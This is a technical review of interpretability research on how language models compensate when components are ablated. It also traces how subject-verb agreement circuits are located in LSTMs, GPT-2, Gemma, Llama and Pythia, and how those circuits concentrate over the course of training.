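These studies ablate a component and see what else changes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this can't distinguish a component that switches on after the ablation from one that was responding to the signal all along, because a single ablation gives only one point on the response curve. They therefore varied the signal in steps.

Their main task was to judge statements of fact as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and in each found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Swapping in the core's activations from the partner statement reduced the model's margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

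The dose λ expresses any value imposed on a core neuron relative to its normal values on the two statements:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the imposed value, m is the midpoint between the two normal values, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, leaving the neuron at 5 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 3 gives a dose of 0, which removes the distinction between true and false, and setting it to 1 gives a dose of −1, which reverses the distinction.

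Setting this neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement it gives a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the signal for "false". Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but individual doses can be large when a pair's two values are close together, and they reached 5.1 in Ahmad and colleagues' data. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 1 about half the time, which changes little, and a dose near −1 the rest of the time.

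The researchers then measured how much later units contributed to the right answer at each dose. These units were mostly single neurons, along with some directions in the output of attention heads and MLP blocks. The contribution, E, is how far the margin falls when a unit takes its value from the partner statement, with the core held at the same strength of dose in both runs. Between −1 and 1, they report a nearly straight line:

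E = own + γλ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about truth. The slope γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it contributes less as the core's signal grows, and a relay if its slope is positive.

One neuron in Qwen has an "own" of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. On the fitted line, its contribution is −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 when the core's signal is removed and −0.63 when the signal is reversed. The neuron works against the right answer at all three doses. Removing the signal weakens this effect by 1.16, which can be mistaken for repair.

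On this view, self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 units that the core could affect as following the law, with 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The models showed the same kind of response before instruction training. Units whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This supports the claim that the dependence is built into the model rather than created by the ablation.

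### How straight is the line?

To count among the 68 units that followed the law, a unit only needed a slope reliably different from zero, even if its response was not linear. Ahmad and colleagues tested linearity separately by fitting each line to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then using it to predict the responses at ½ and −½. The lines captured 65% to 91% of the variance in those new measurements, depending on the model.

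A quadratic curve fitted the new points about six times better than the straight line by the study's error measure, and joining neighbouring measurements did about four times better. The researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth curves, but it does count against a component that switches on abruptly when the signal falls below some level. Beyond full reversal, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

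However, a smooth response does not rule out a takeover. Suppose the toy model's standby component could also make up for a reversed signal. It would contribute 0 at a dose of 1 and 3.6 at a dose of 0, fitting the law perfectly with an "own" of 3.6 and a slope of −3.6. Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, even though it can take over completely.

Some of the measured units show a milder version of this pattern. One direction in a Mistral attention head has an "own" of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it already supports the right answer in the intact model and supports it slightly more when the core's signal is gone. "Release of opposition" is a poor description of this change. The sign of the slope alone does not distinguish a component that opposes the right answer less from one that supports it more.

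### The names circuit again

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on GPT-2 Small, using heads that earlier work had identified. They varied the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten circuit heads in the two layers above. To pass this test, a head needed a reliable slope and a response that was not mainly curved. Seven of the ten heads passed, all with negative slopes: the copy-suppression head 10.7, the remaining name mover 10.0, and five heads that the researchers class as backups.

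Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, seven times the next largest. This fits the copy-suppression account, in which the head suppresses a prediction less as that prediction weakens. "Opposition" describes head 10.0 less well, because that head promotes the correct name in the intact model.

Of the three heads that did not pass, 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded, although Wang and colleagues had listed them among the four backups that most resemble name movers. Wang and colleagues knocked out head 10.0 as well as the two heads removed in this experiment, but a strong backup should have responded to the loss of those two. The third head, 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled head 10.7. This matches the link between these two heads in *Copy Suppression*.

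The result depends partly on the measurement from the intact model. Without that measurement, two of the heads that the intervention can reach no longer had a reliable slope, and one head that it cannot reach appeared to have one.

### How far the dose law supports a general claim

Earlier researchers thought self-repair lacked an explanation, and Ahmad and colleagues propose the release of existing opposition. Their evidence is strongest for true/false judgements. Four models from different developers gave similar results, but all were tested on the same task, with the answer always at the same position. The names circuit adds evidence from a second task, covering ten heads in one small model.

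They selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". This search favours units that act directly on the answer, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays doesn't show how common either is in a model. The search could easily have missed a component that compensates by moving information between positions.

The study also does not settle what part LayerNorm plays. In three of the models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units the researchers audited. Ablation often shrinks the final vector, but the researchers instead swapped the core's signal, which need not shrink it. They say the audit does not apply to deletion, so it does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate of 30%.

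The dose law may explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. If resample ablation gives a different dose each time, the apparent repair should vary too. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text. They also state that their results do not rule out a component that barely depends on the core in the intact model and becomes active only after ablation. The general claim is therefore still a plausible hypothesis, and the results show only that several supposed backups also respond to the signal in the intact model.

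### From names and facts to verb forms

None of these measurements isolates subject-verb agreement. Wang and colleagues studied names, McGrath and colleagues studied facts, and Ahmad and colleagues studied both. Rushing and Nanda averaged over next tokens of every kind. The mechanisms could occur in agreement too, but these results don't show how large their effect would be.

Whether compensation indicates redundancy depends on its type. Suppose a single component adds 6 to the agreement gap after "The keys to the cabinet", and a counterweight subtracts 40% of that contribution, leaving a gap of 3.6. Removing the component also ends the subtraction, so the gap falls by 3.6 instead of 6, and Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 2.4. Yet the component's necessity is 100%, because the gap is now 0 and the model no longer prefers "are" to "is".

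A counterweight that only weakens therefore can't explain why agreement survives an ablation. Some other component has to supply the subject's number, either all the time or only after the ablation. The same is true of the names circuit. GPT-2 Small kept 95% of its preference for the right name with all three name movers removed, so other parts of the model must have been promoting that name over the other.

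Direct effects may not capture every step in agreement. A head can carry the plural from "keys" to "cabinet" without raising the logit of "are", because a later MLP block may turn the plural signal into a verb preference. The head's direct effect would be close to zero even if the model relied on it completely. If a second head began carrying the number after the first was removed, Rushing and Nanda's formula would record little or no self-repair, although the model had a true backup. McGrath and colleagues raise a similar possibility for facts. The attention block that restores the answer's logit may also be replacing information that later blocks need, and they say that only ablating several components would show whether it does.

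## Have compact agreement circuits been found in other models?

Lepori and colleagues searched only one model, GPT-2 Medium. In other models, researchers have traced agreement to two memory units, a single attention head or a few hundred neurons. These results are the best evidence against a general claim that language models handle agreement redundantly, but their strength depends on what the researchers did to each model. A faithful circuit may be only half of the mechanism, like one of the two copies in the toy model. Forcing one component to encode the opposite grammatical number can also change the verb while another component still carries the correct number. Researchers can rule out a second circuit only by removing the first and finding that agreement collapses.

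### Two memory units in an LSTM

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in memory units. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with 1,300 units that had learned to predict words in Wikipedia text. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested agreement on constructed sentences. After phrases like "the boys near the car", the intact model preferred "greet" to "greets" in 92.0% of cases. Removing unit 776 lowered this to 48.0%, about chance. After phrases like "the boy near the cars", removing unit 988 lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%. No other unit had effects like these. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones.

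The units hold the number by means of gates, which the network sets afresh at each word:

new content = forget gate × old content + input gate × candidate content

Both gates range from 0 to 1. A unit can keep "plural" across "near the car" if its input gate opens at "boys" and then drops to near 0, while its forget gate stays near 1. Units 776 and 988 do roughly this. Unit 1150 is active from the subject to the verb, and its exceptionally strong connections to the gates of 776 and 988 push those gates toward values that preserve what the two units store.

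This is good evidence of necessity, but only on hard sentences. On the easiest ones, such as "the boy probably greets the guy", removing any single unit did little harm. Lakretz and colleagues could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network, although the other units switched to the number of each new noun. Removing ten of these short-range units together hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

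The same network therefore depends on one unit in hard sentences but has redundancy in easy ones. The short-range units can replace that unit only when the nearest noun is the subject, because after "the boys near the car" they hold the grammatical number of "car". Tests on ordinary text can make this difference harder to see. On the natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 lowered it by less than ten percentage points.

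Transformers may not behave the same way. An LSTM has to carry the subject's number in its memory from word to word, but a transformer's attention heads can attend to "boys" from the verb position in every layer, so the number doesn't have to pass through one unit.

### Single neurons in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for agreement neurons in transformers, mainly in GPT-2 models with 6 to 48 layers. They kept the sentence as it was, set one neuron to the value it would have had with an opposite-number subject, and measured the effect on the verb:

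indirect effect = (r after the swap / r before the swap) − 1

Here r is the probability of the incorrect verb form divided by that of the correct one. An indirect effect of 0 means the neuron made no difference, and an effect of 1 means swapping it doubled the odds of the wrong verb.

In GPT-2, the neurons' effects followed two patterns, one of which appeared only when the subject and verb were adjacent. This resembles the LSTM's division between short-range and long-range agreement. Agreement relied on similar neurons in sentences with similar structures. In larger models, the mechanism looked much the same but was spread across more layers.

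These swaps test the sufficiency of one neuron at a time. Finlayson and colleagues left sets of neurons to future work, so their results show which neurons carry number, but not whether a small group of them could decide the verb or what happens to agreement when those neurons are removed. The same method gave inconsistent results for attention heads, which later work found to be central to agreement in a different family of models.

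### One attention head in Gemma 2B

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2B on sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. Each sentence had a singular and a plural version. They patched activations from one version's run into the other's and measured how far the logits moved towards the first version's verb.

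In the early layers, copying the vector at the subject noun changed the verb. By the middle layers, the word "that" and the verb inside the relative clause had also received information from the subject. The attention block in layer 13 then brought the number to the last position, where MLP blocks from layer 13 onwards converted it into a preference for one verb form. Of the individual heads at the last position, head 7 in layer 13, or L13H7, had the largest effect. (The main head in the circuit that Yao and colleagues propose for Pythia-1b is also L13 H7, but the label only gives a position, and these are different models.)

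The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to this head's outputs. Outputs for singular and plural subjects separated cleanly along the first direction. A single neuron in the layer-13 MLP block, number 2069, accounts for most of that block's contribution to the verb. The head's output raises this neuron's value for plural subjects and lowers it for singular ones. Neurons in Gemma can take large values of either sign, and this one promotes "are" and "were" when positive and "is", "has" and "was" when negative.

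The same head had a large effect in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction they had found with English sentences and added a multiple of it to the head's output on Spanish ones:

new output = old output ± α × number direction

Adding the direction made the model choose plural verbs for singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other top predictions hardly changed. This suggests that the model does more than link particular nouns to particular verbs, because links between English words would not flip Spanish verbs. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) had already reported that languages share agreement neurons in models that predict the next word.

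Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have similar heads in other positions. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb, but fully reversed it only when the subject was plural. All three models come from one family, so the pattern may not extend to other families.

Patching and steering both show that L13H7 is sufficient to set the verb's number. Neither removes the head, so neither shows whether the model needs it. Steering is especially weak evidence against a second copy, because the researchers chose α large enough to work. In the toy model, replacing one copy's signal with its natural opposite only produces a tie, but replacing it with −3 brings the sum of the two copies to −2 and completely reverses the verb's number.

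Patching uses natural activation values, so its results are harder to dismiss, but it also identified another candidate, head L17H4. This head had the second-largest effect and attends to the subject noun itself, whereas L13H7 spreads its attention widely. L17H4 could contribute part of the gap or supply the grammatical number independently. A third head, L17H7, worked against the correct verb and might do so less strongly if L13H7 were missing, as opposing heads in other circuits do. The published tests don't show whether agreement in Gemma 2B would collapse without L13H7 or barely change.

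### From 12 heads to 125 in GPT-2 Small

In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) tried to build a circuit using only attention heads, of which GPT-2 Small has 144. Africa ranked the heads by how much patching each one changed the logit difference between the two verb forms, then added them one by one, keeping those that improved accuracy. To test a circuit, Africa applied resample ablation to every head outside it and left the MLP blocks intact.

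Africa first searched for a circuit in the base setting, where a singular name such as "Alice" should be followed by "walks" rather than "walk". Africa then added heads to this base circuit for each harder setting.

| Setting | Example | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Alice → walks | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plural | Alice and Bob → walk | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
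| Pronoun | She → walks | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Negation | Alice does not → walk | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Past tense | Alice → walked | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Opening adverb | Surprisingly, Alice → walks | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | Alice → eats | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All combined | | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The base setting hardly tests agreement, although the 12-head circuit looks compact and nearly as accurate as the model. The subjects in this setting are all singular, so a circuit that favoured "walks" after any subject would pass. The model is also unreliable on these bare prompts. Its accuracy is 0.70, against 0.50 for guessing, and Africa reports 0.63 for the same setting in another table.

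The plural setting is the one that shows whether the circuit responds to number. There, the circuit with 23 heads scores 0.53, which recovers only 8% of the model's advantage over guessing. The combined circuit recovers 60% of that advantage, but it contains 87% of all the heads, so it is hard to call it a circuit.

The growth from 12 heads to 125 doesn't measure the difficulty of agreement alone, because negation requires the base form of the verb whatever the subject is, and the past-tense prompts test tense. The full model does best on the richest prompts. Africa suggests that this might be because they engage several redundant pathways or simply because they contain clearer cues, but doesn't test either idea. Africa also warns that a greedy search can miss heads that matter only in combination, so the poor plural circuit is weak evidence that no good one exists.

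The main results measure only faithfulness. Africa also reports that ablating five heads shared by all the settings drastically reduces performance, which suggests that they are necessary. However, two of those heads are in the first layer, where damage can disrupt much of the later computation whether or not the heads deal with number.

### Ablating the most responsive 1%

The studies described so far selected components by their effect on the verb, but Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, selected units by how they respond to errors, a method neuroscientists use to locate brain regions. They used BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena in English, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they recorded every unit in the residual stream at the last token and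 selected the 1% whose activation differed most in size between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

The selection was stable, as the sets of units selected from two halves of the data for the same phenomenon overlapped by 63% to 95%. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for a random 1% of units. The drop was 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B, 12.72 in Mistral-7B and 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

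The advantage over random units shrank under other conditions:

| Units removed | Replacement value | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 1% | mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Mean-ablating the selected units did only about two points more damage than mean-ablating random ones, so it is hard to say how much of the loss is specific to grammar.

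Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested necessity directly by removing the units that respond most strongly to a grammatical error. Most of the models kept most of their ability to spot the error. Redundancy would explain that, but so would a poor choice of units, since a unit that reacts after an error has appeared may not help choose the right verb beforehand. They also measured accuracy rather than the gap, and averaged it over all 67 phenomena, most of which have nothing to do with agreement.

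Among the subject-verb tests, the selected sets shared 40% of their units on average. Sets for different types of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement and the match between "these" and "keys", shared 15% to 23%. Agreement shared only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another word and left the grammar intact. The units that responded to this change shared 13% with the agreement sets. Different kinds of agreement therefore seem to use some of the same units, though the lowest overlap, 15%, is close to the control. This overlap shows that one unit serves several constructions, but not how many units could each support a single construction on their own.

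### Sparse features

Units in the residual stream are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, plus whatever it fails to capture:

activation = Σ (strength of feature × direction of feature) + constant + error

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built agreement circuits with features as the nodes in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They estimated how much the verb prediction would change if each feature took its value from the sentence with the opposite subject number, and kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold. They used four types of sentence, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like".

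They then scored each circuit twice with the same formula:

score = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the average preference between the two verb forms, m(circuit) is its value when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated, and m(nothing) is its value when every node is mean-ablated. The formula gives faithfulness when applied to the circuit, and the result should be near 1. Deleting the circuit and applying the formula to the rest of the model tests completeness, and should give a value near 0. If the fully ablated model has no preference, the circuit's necessity is 1 minus this second value.

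About 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the agreement behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining just half of that behaviour took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance.

Two choices make these circuits look a little more compact than they are. The researchers left the first third of each model out of the evaluation, because the early layers mostly process specific words and the test sentences used different words. The circuits can also include the autoencoders' errors as nodes, and each error node is a whole vector that may hold a lot of information. Removing the residual-stream errors made the circuits much less faithful. The deletion result is less affected by this second choice, because it held even when all the errors stayed in the model.

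Marks and colleagues examined smaller circuits in detail for sentences with a relative clause, such as "The girls that the teacher sees". In both models they found two pathways. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promotes matching verbs. The other uses features that detect the boundaries of the clause to carry that information to the end of the clause. The pathways could be redundant, each able to produce the correct verb alone, or each could supply part of the preference for it. The circuits, of 86 and 223 nodes, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the two pathways together leave most of that preference unexplained.

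### Why neuron circuits looked large

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced much of the gap between 500 features and 50,000 neurons to what earlier researchers had counted as a neuron. The gap had suggested that agreement circuits are compact only when described in terms of an autoencoder's features.

An MLP block first computes the activations of many hidden neurons, each through its own nonlinear function. It then multiplies those activations by a matrix to produce the output that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies treated each coordinate of that output as a neuron. But one hidden neuron usually writes to most of these coordinates, so its signal can look like a code spread over thousands of units.

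Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same four sentence types and found that counting hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap by ranking the neurons with relevance patching instead of the usual method, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages a neuron's estimated influence over several steps between its values on two sentences. Relevance patching replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when estimating influence and needs only one backward pass through the model. *RelP* (2025) had also found that relevance patching gave more faithful neuron circuits for agreement than integrated gradients.

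With both changes, around 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences. The researchers used the approximations only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model. A second, equally good set of neurons outside the circuit would have made completeness poor. This result is the strongest evidence against wholesale redundancy in any of these models.

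Removing coordinates of the residual stream, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, may have only small effects even if the mechanism involves few hidden neurons.

A complete circuit can still contain redundancy. In the toy model, a circuit made of both copies and the component that reads them scores perfectly on both tests, even though it needs only one of the copies. Arora and colleagues deleted their neurons as a group, so their scores don't show whether half of them would have been enough. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. In a separate test that started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections between them.

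Components upstream of the neurons can also be redundant. The circuit's nodes are all in MLP blocks, and the attention heads kept running during the tests. Suppose two heads each carry "plural" from "keys" to "cabinet", and the same small group of neurons takes input from both. Removing one head would then leave agreement intact, even though removing the neurons would destroy it. The same applies to the feature circuits, whose pathways converge on features that promote a particular verb form. Deleting those features would stop agreement however many pathways led to them.

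## Does the agreement mechanism become more concentrated during training?

Studies of fully trained models can't show whether agreement depended on more components earlier in training. If training prunes the mechanism, how redundant a model looks may depend on how long it was trained. Yao and colleagues tracked agreement during the training of Pythia-1b and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each.

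The Pythia models suit this question because their developers published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points during training. Training took 143,000 steps, each of which updated the model's weights using about two million tokens. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) produced nine of the ten Pythia-410m versions by repeating the training with a new random seed each time. The seed changes the starting weights and which text goes into each batch, but not the architecture, settings or source data.

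### Agreement within 2,000 steps

Yao and colleagues used minimal pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", with 400 pairs to search for components and 192 others to test them. They compared the probabilities of "is", "was" and "has" with those of "are", "were" and "have".

Up to step 512, the models preferred singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural. Their behaviour changed little after step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training. The ten Pythia-410m models had a median accuracy of 96.9% and a median agreement gap of 3.35 at step 2,000, compared with 91.7% and 3.39 at the end. Over the same period, Pythia-1b's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% and its gap grew from 3.21 to 3.48. Its remaining errors were on sentences with an opposite-number distractor.

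### Counting neurons at the subject

To find the neurons that register the subject's number, the researchers scored every MLP neuron at the position of the subject noun with relevance patching:

score = neuron's activation × gradient of the agreement gap, averaged over sentences

The score is only an estimate of how strongly a neuron supports the right verb, so the researchers tested the top-ranked neurons by intervening on them as a group. They measured how large the group had to be to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency:

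k₅₀ = smallest k for which the top k neurons have necessity ≥ 50% and sufficiency ≥ 50%

They tried only group sizes that are powers of two and interpolated between them, which makes the counts approximate.

| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410m, seed 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
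| 410m, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 410m, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |
| 410m, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| 410m, seed 6 | 569 | 198 | 109 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 410m, seed 7 | 473 | 90 | 29 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 410m, seed 8 | 467 | 114 | 42 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| 410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |

Every count ends below where it started, usually far below, but some rise during training. Pythia-1b needed 21 neurons at step 18,000, twice as many at step 50,000 and 31 at the end. Seeds 2 and 9 also ended with about twice as many neurons as at their lowest point.

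The smaller sets consist mostly of neurons from the larger ones. All 21 of Pythia-1b's neurons at step 18,000 were among its 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Training seems to have removed neurons from the early mechanism more than it added new ones.

Because of the necessity condition, k₅₀ would have to include both copies in the toy model, which makes it more informative about redundancy than a faithfulness score would be. A low k₅₀ therefore means that half the gap depends on a few neurons. A high k₅₀ is harder to interpret, because 555 neurons might each contribute a small share, or many of them might be duplicates.

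The count also depends on how well the neurons are ranked and on the 50% threshold. With a 70% threshold, Pythia-1b's count rose again at the final checkpoint, probably because neurons at the verb position had become more important by then. Another check supported the trend. The researchers added 1,024 top-ranked neurons to the main attention heads and measured the gain in necessity and sufficiency. The best 16 neurons accounted for 12% of the gain in necessity and 18% of the gain in sufficiency at step 2,000, and for 52% and 65% at the end of training.

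### From particular words to general classes

Yao and colleagues don't know why this happens. They compare it with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later develops a sparser, more general solution. They suggest that the model first learns a mix of useful features, which then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised circuit.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found changes in Pythia-1b that fit this idea. They trained a crosscoder on checkpoints of the model taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 136,000). A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints. For each feature, they estimated how its effect on agreement was divided among the checkpoints. A feature that detects the singular noun "woman" had 55% of its effect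 at the first checkpoint. A feature that detects plural nouns for people, such as "students", had 2% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 68% at the second and 30% at the last.

If the early model relied on many detectors for particular words, it would need many neurons to cover all the subjects, but few of them would matter for any one sentence. Removing one would do little harm on average, even if no other neuron duplicated its function. However, Bayazit and colleagues examined only the middle layer, estimated effects from gradients, labelled features by hand, and did not connect particular features to the neurons in the shrinking sets.

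They also saw continued change outside Pythia. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but activations on the agreement sentences kept changing until 3 trillion. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for separate languages partly merged. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) also reports that BLOOM's agreement circuits grew more alike across languages. These results don't measure whether the models needed fewer components for agreement.

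### Two runs with loss spikes

Seeds 3 and 4 behaved differently from the rest. Their neuron counts jumped around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. Training loss, the measure of prediction error, spiked at the same points. Van der Wal and colleagues had already singled out both seeds because of these spikes and drops in their benchmark scores.

Seed 3 could still make verbs agree throughout the disruption, but none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were in the final set of 30. Seed 4 lost much of this ability and relearned it, but its final set had 255 neurons and included only one of the earlier 35. Yao and colleagues think training ended before seed 4's set could shrink again.

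Seed 3 shows that a model can keep the behaviour while the neurons behind it change almost completely. This looks like redundancy, since other neurons may already have carried the subject's number. But the weights were still changing, so training could also have built the replacement within a few hundred steps. That can't happen in an ablation, where the weights stay fixed after the component is removed.

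### A different head carries the number

The subject's number still has to reach the verb position. The researchers intervened on one attention head at a time there and scored it by whichever was lower, its necessity or its sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, three heads dominated at different times:

| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | below 2% |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 4% |
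| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The neurons' route to the verb changed along with the heads. To trace a subject neuron's route, the researchers swapped its activation and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the swap while holding fixed what one head read from that position. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the top neurons worked mainly through L15 H7, later through both heads, and by the end mainly through L13 H7.

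At every checkpoint, the three heads' separate scores add up to between 77% and 93%. If two heads had each held a complete copy of the subject's number, both would have scored close to zero. The handover therefore looks more like shares of the gap moving from one head to another than like a spare copy replacing the original. This evidence is only suggestive, because partial compensation could lower the individual scores.

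Most of the smaller models did not concentrate in this way. The leading head changed in six of the ten Pythia-410m seeds, and the top three changed in all of them. From step 2,000 to the end, the leading head's score fell in eight seeds, and the median across all ten fell from about 69% to 54%. Most seeds therefore came to depend less on single heads, even as the number of subject neurons shrank. Seeds 2 and 9 ended with the weakest leading heads (34% and 32%) and, apart from seed 4, the most subject neurons.

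A falling head score could mean that more heads contribute to agreement or that some can now compensate when another is removed. Whether agreement becomes more concentrated therefore depends on what one counts. It clearly became more concentrated in the neurons at the subject, but among the heads, only Pythia-1b and two of the ten seeds moved toward greater concentration.

### The final circuit in Pythia-1b

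Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, L13 H7, for the fully trained Pythia-1b. Ten of the neurons are at the subject position and respond strongly to plural nouns but hardly at all to singular nouns or non-nouns. L13 H7 carries the number to the verb position, where the other eight neurons act on the verb forms. Three of these support the correct form and five oppose it. Ablating all five opposing neurons together widens the gap between the correct and incorrect forms by 25%.

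The head's output for agreement is a list of 256 numbers, but the researchers found that a single direction in that space accounts for its whole effect. They used Distributed Alignment Search, which learns the direction whose value best controls the behaviour when swapped between sentences. Ablating the rest of the head's output did no harm and slightly widened the gap, to 3.64.

| Component | Gap left after ablation | Necessity | Sufficiency |
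|---|---|---|---|
| One direction in L13 H7 | 1.01 | 71% | 71% |
| L13 H7 | 1.15 | 67% | 68% |
| Circuit: L13 H7 and 18 neurons | 0.76 | 78% | 83% |
| L13 H7 and all MLP neurons in the search area | 0.58 | 83% | 88% |

The last row includes about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit, but adds only five percentage points on either measure.

The circuit also works on sentences the researchers did not use to find it. Its necessity was 76% to 86% across relative clauses and 73% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. New subject nouns and less common verbs made little difference to its sufficiency, but an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced it sharply, to 42%. The original verb therefore remained more likely even with the whole circuit swapped. The researchers suspect that the neurons at the verb position are specialised for predictions right after a noun.

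With no distractor, as in "The guard", necessity was 67%. The intact gap on these sentences was 6.49, so about 2.1 remained after ablation, enough to make the correct verb eight times as probable as the wrong one. The subject is the last word here, so the model doesn't need to carry its number forward from an earlier word. Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM likewise had more ways to get easy sentences right.

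### What survives the ablation

Even in this model, removing the most important components doesn't eliminate agreement. The model still gives the correct verb a higher probability on average, by about 3.2 to one without L13 H7 and 2.1 to one without the whole circuit. It may still favour the wrong verb on some sentences, because a distractor can outweigh a small remaining margin, as in the toy model. The published figures include the average gap after ablation but not the accuracy.

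Removing the rest of the search area as well eliminates 0.18 of the remaining 0.76. The other 0.58 must come from outside that area. L15 H2, with a score of 14%, is one likely source. If its contribution added to that of L13 H7, removing both heads would leave a gap of about 0.66. A much smaller gap would suggest that L15 H2 partly compensates for the loss of L13 H7, but the researchers did not report removing both.

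Neurons at the preposition are another likely source. Late in training, L13 H7 reads the number from words such as "near" as well as from the subject, and that route has about half the effect of the direct one. The circuit includes none of the preposition's neurons. It also leaves out the first layer's MLP, which may construct the number signal, because ablating that MLP damages predictions in general.

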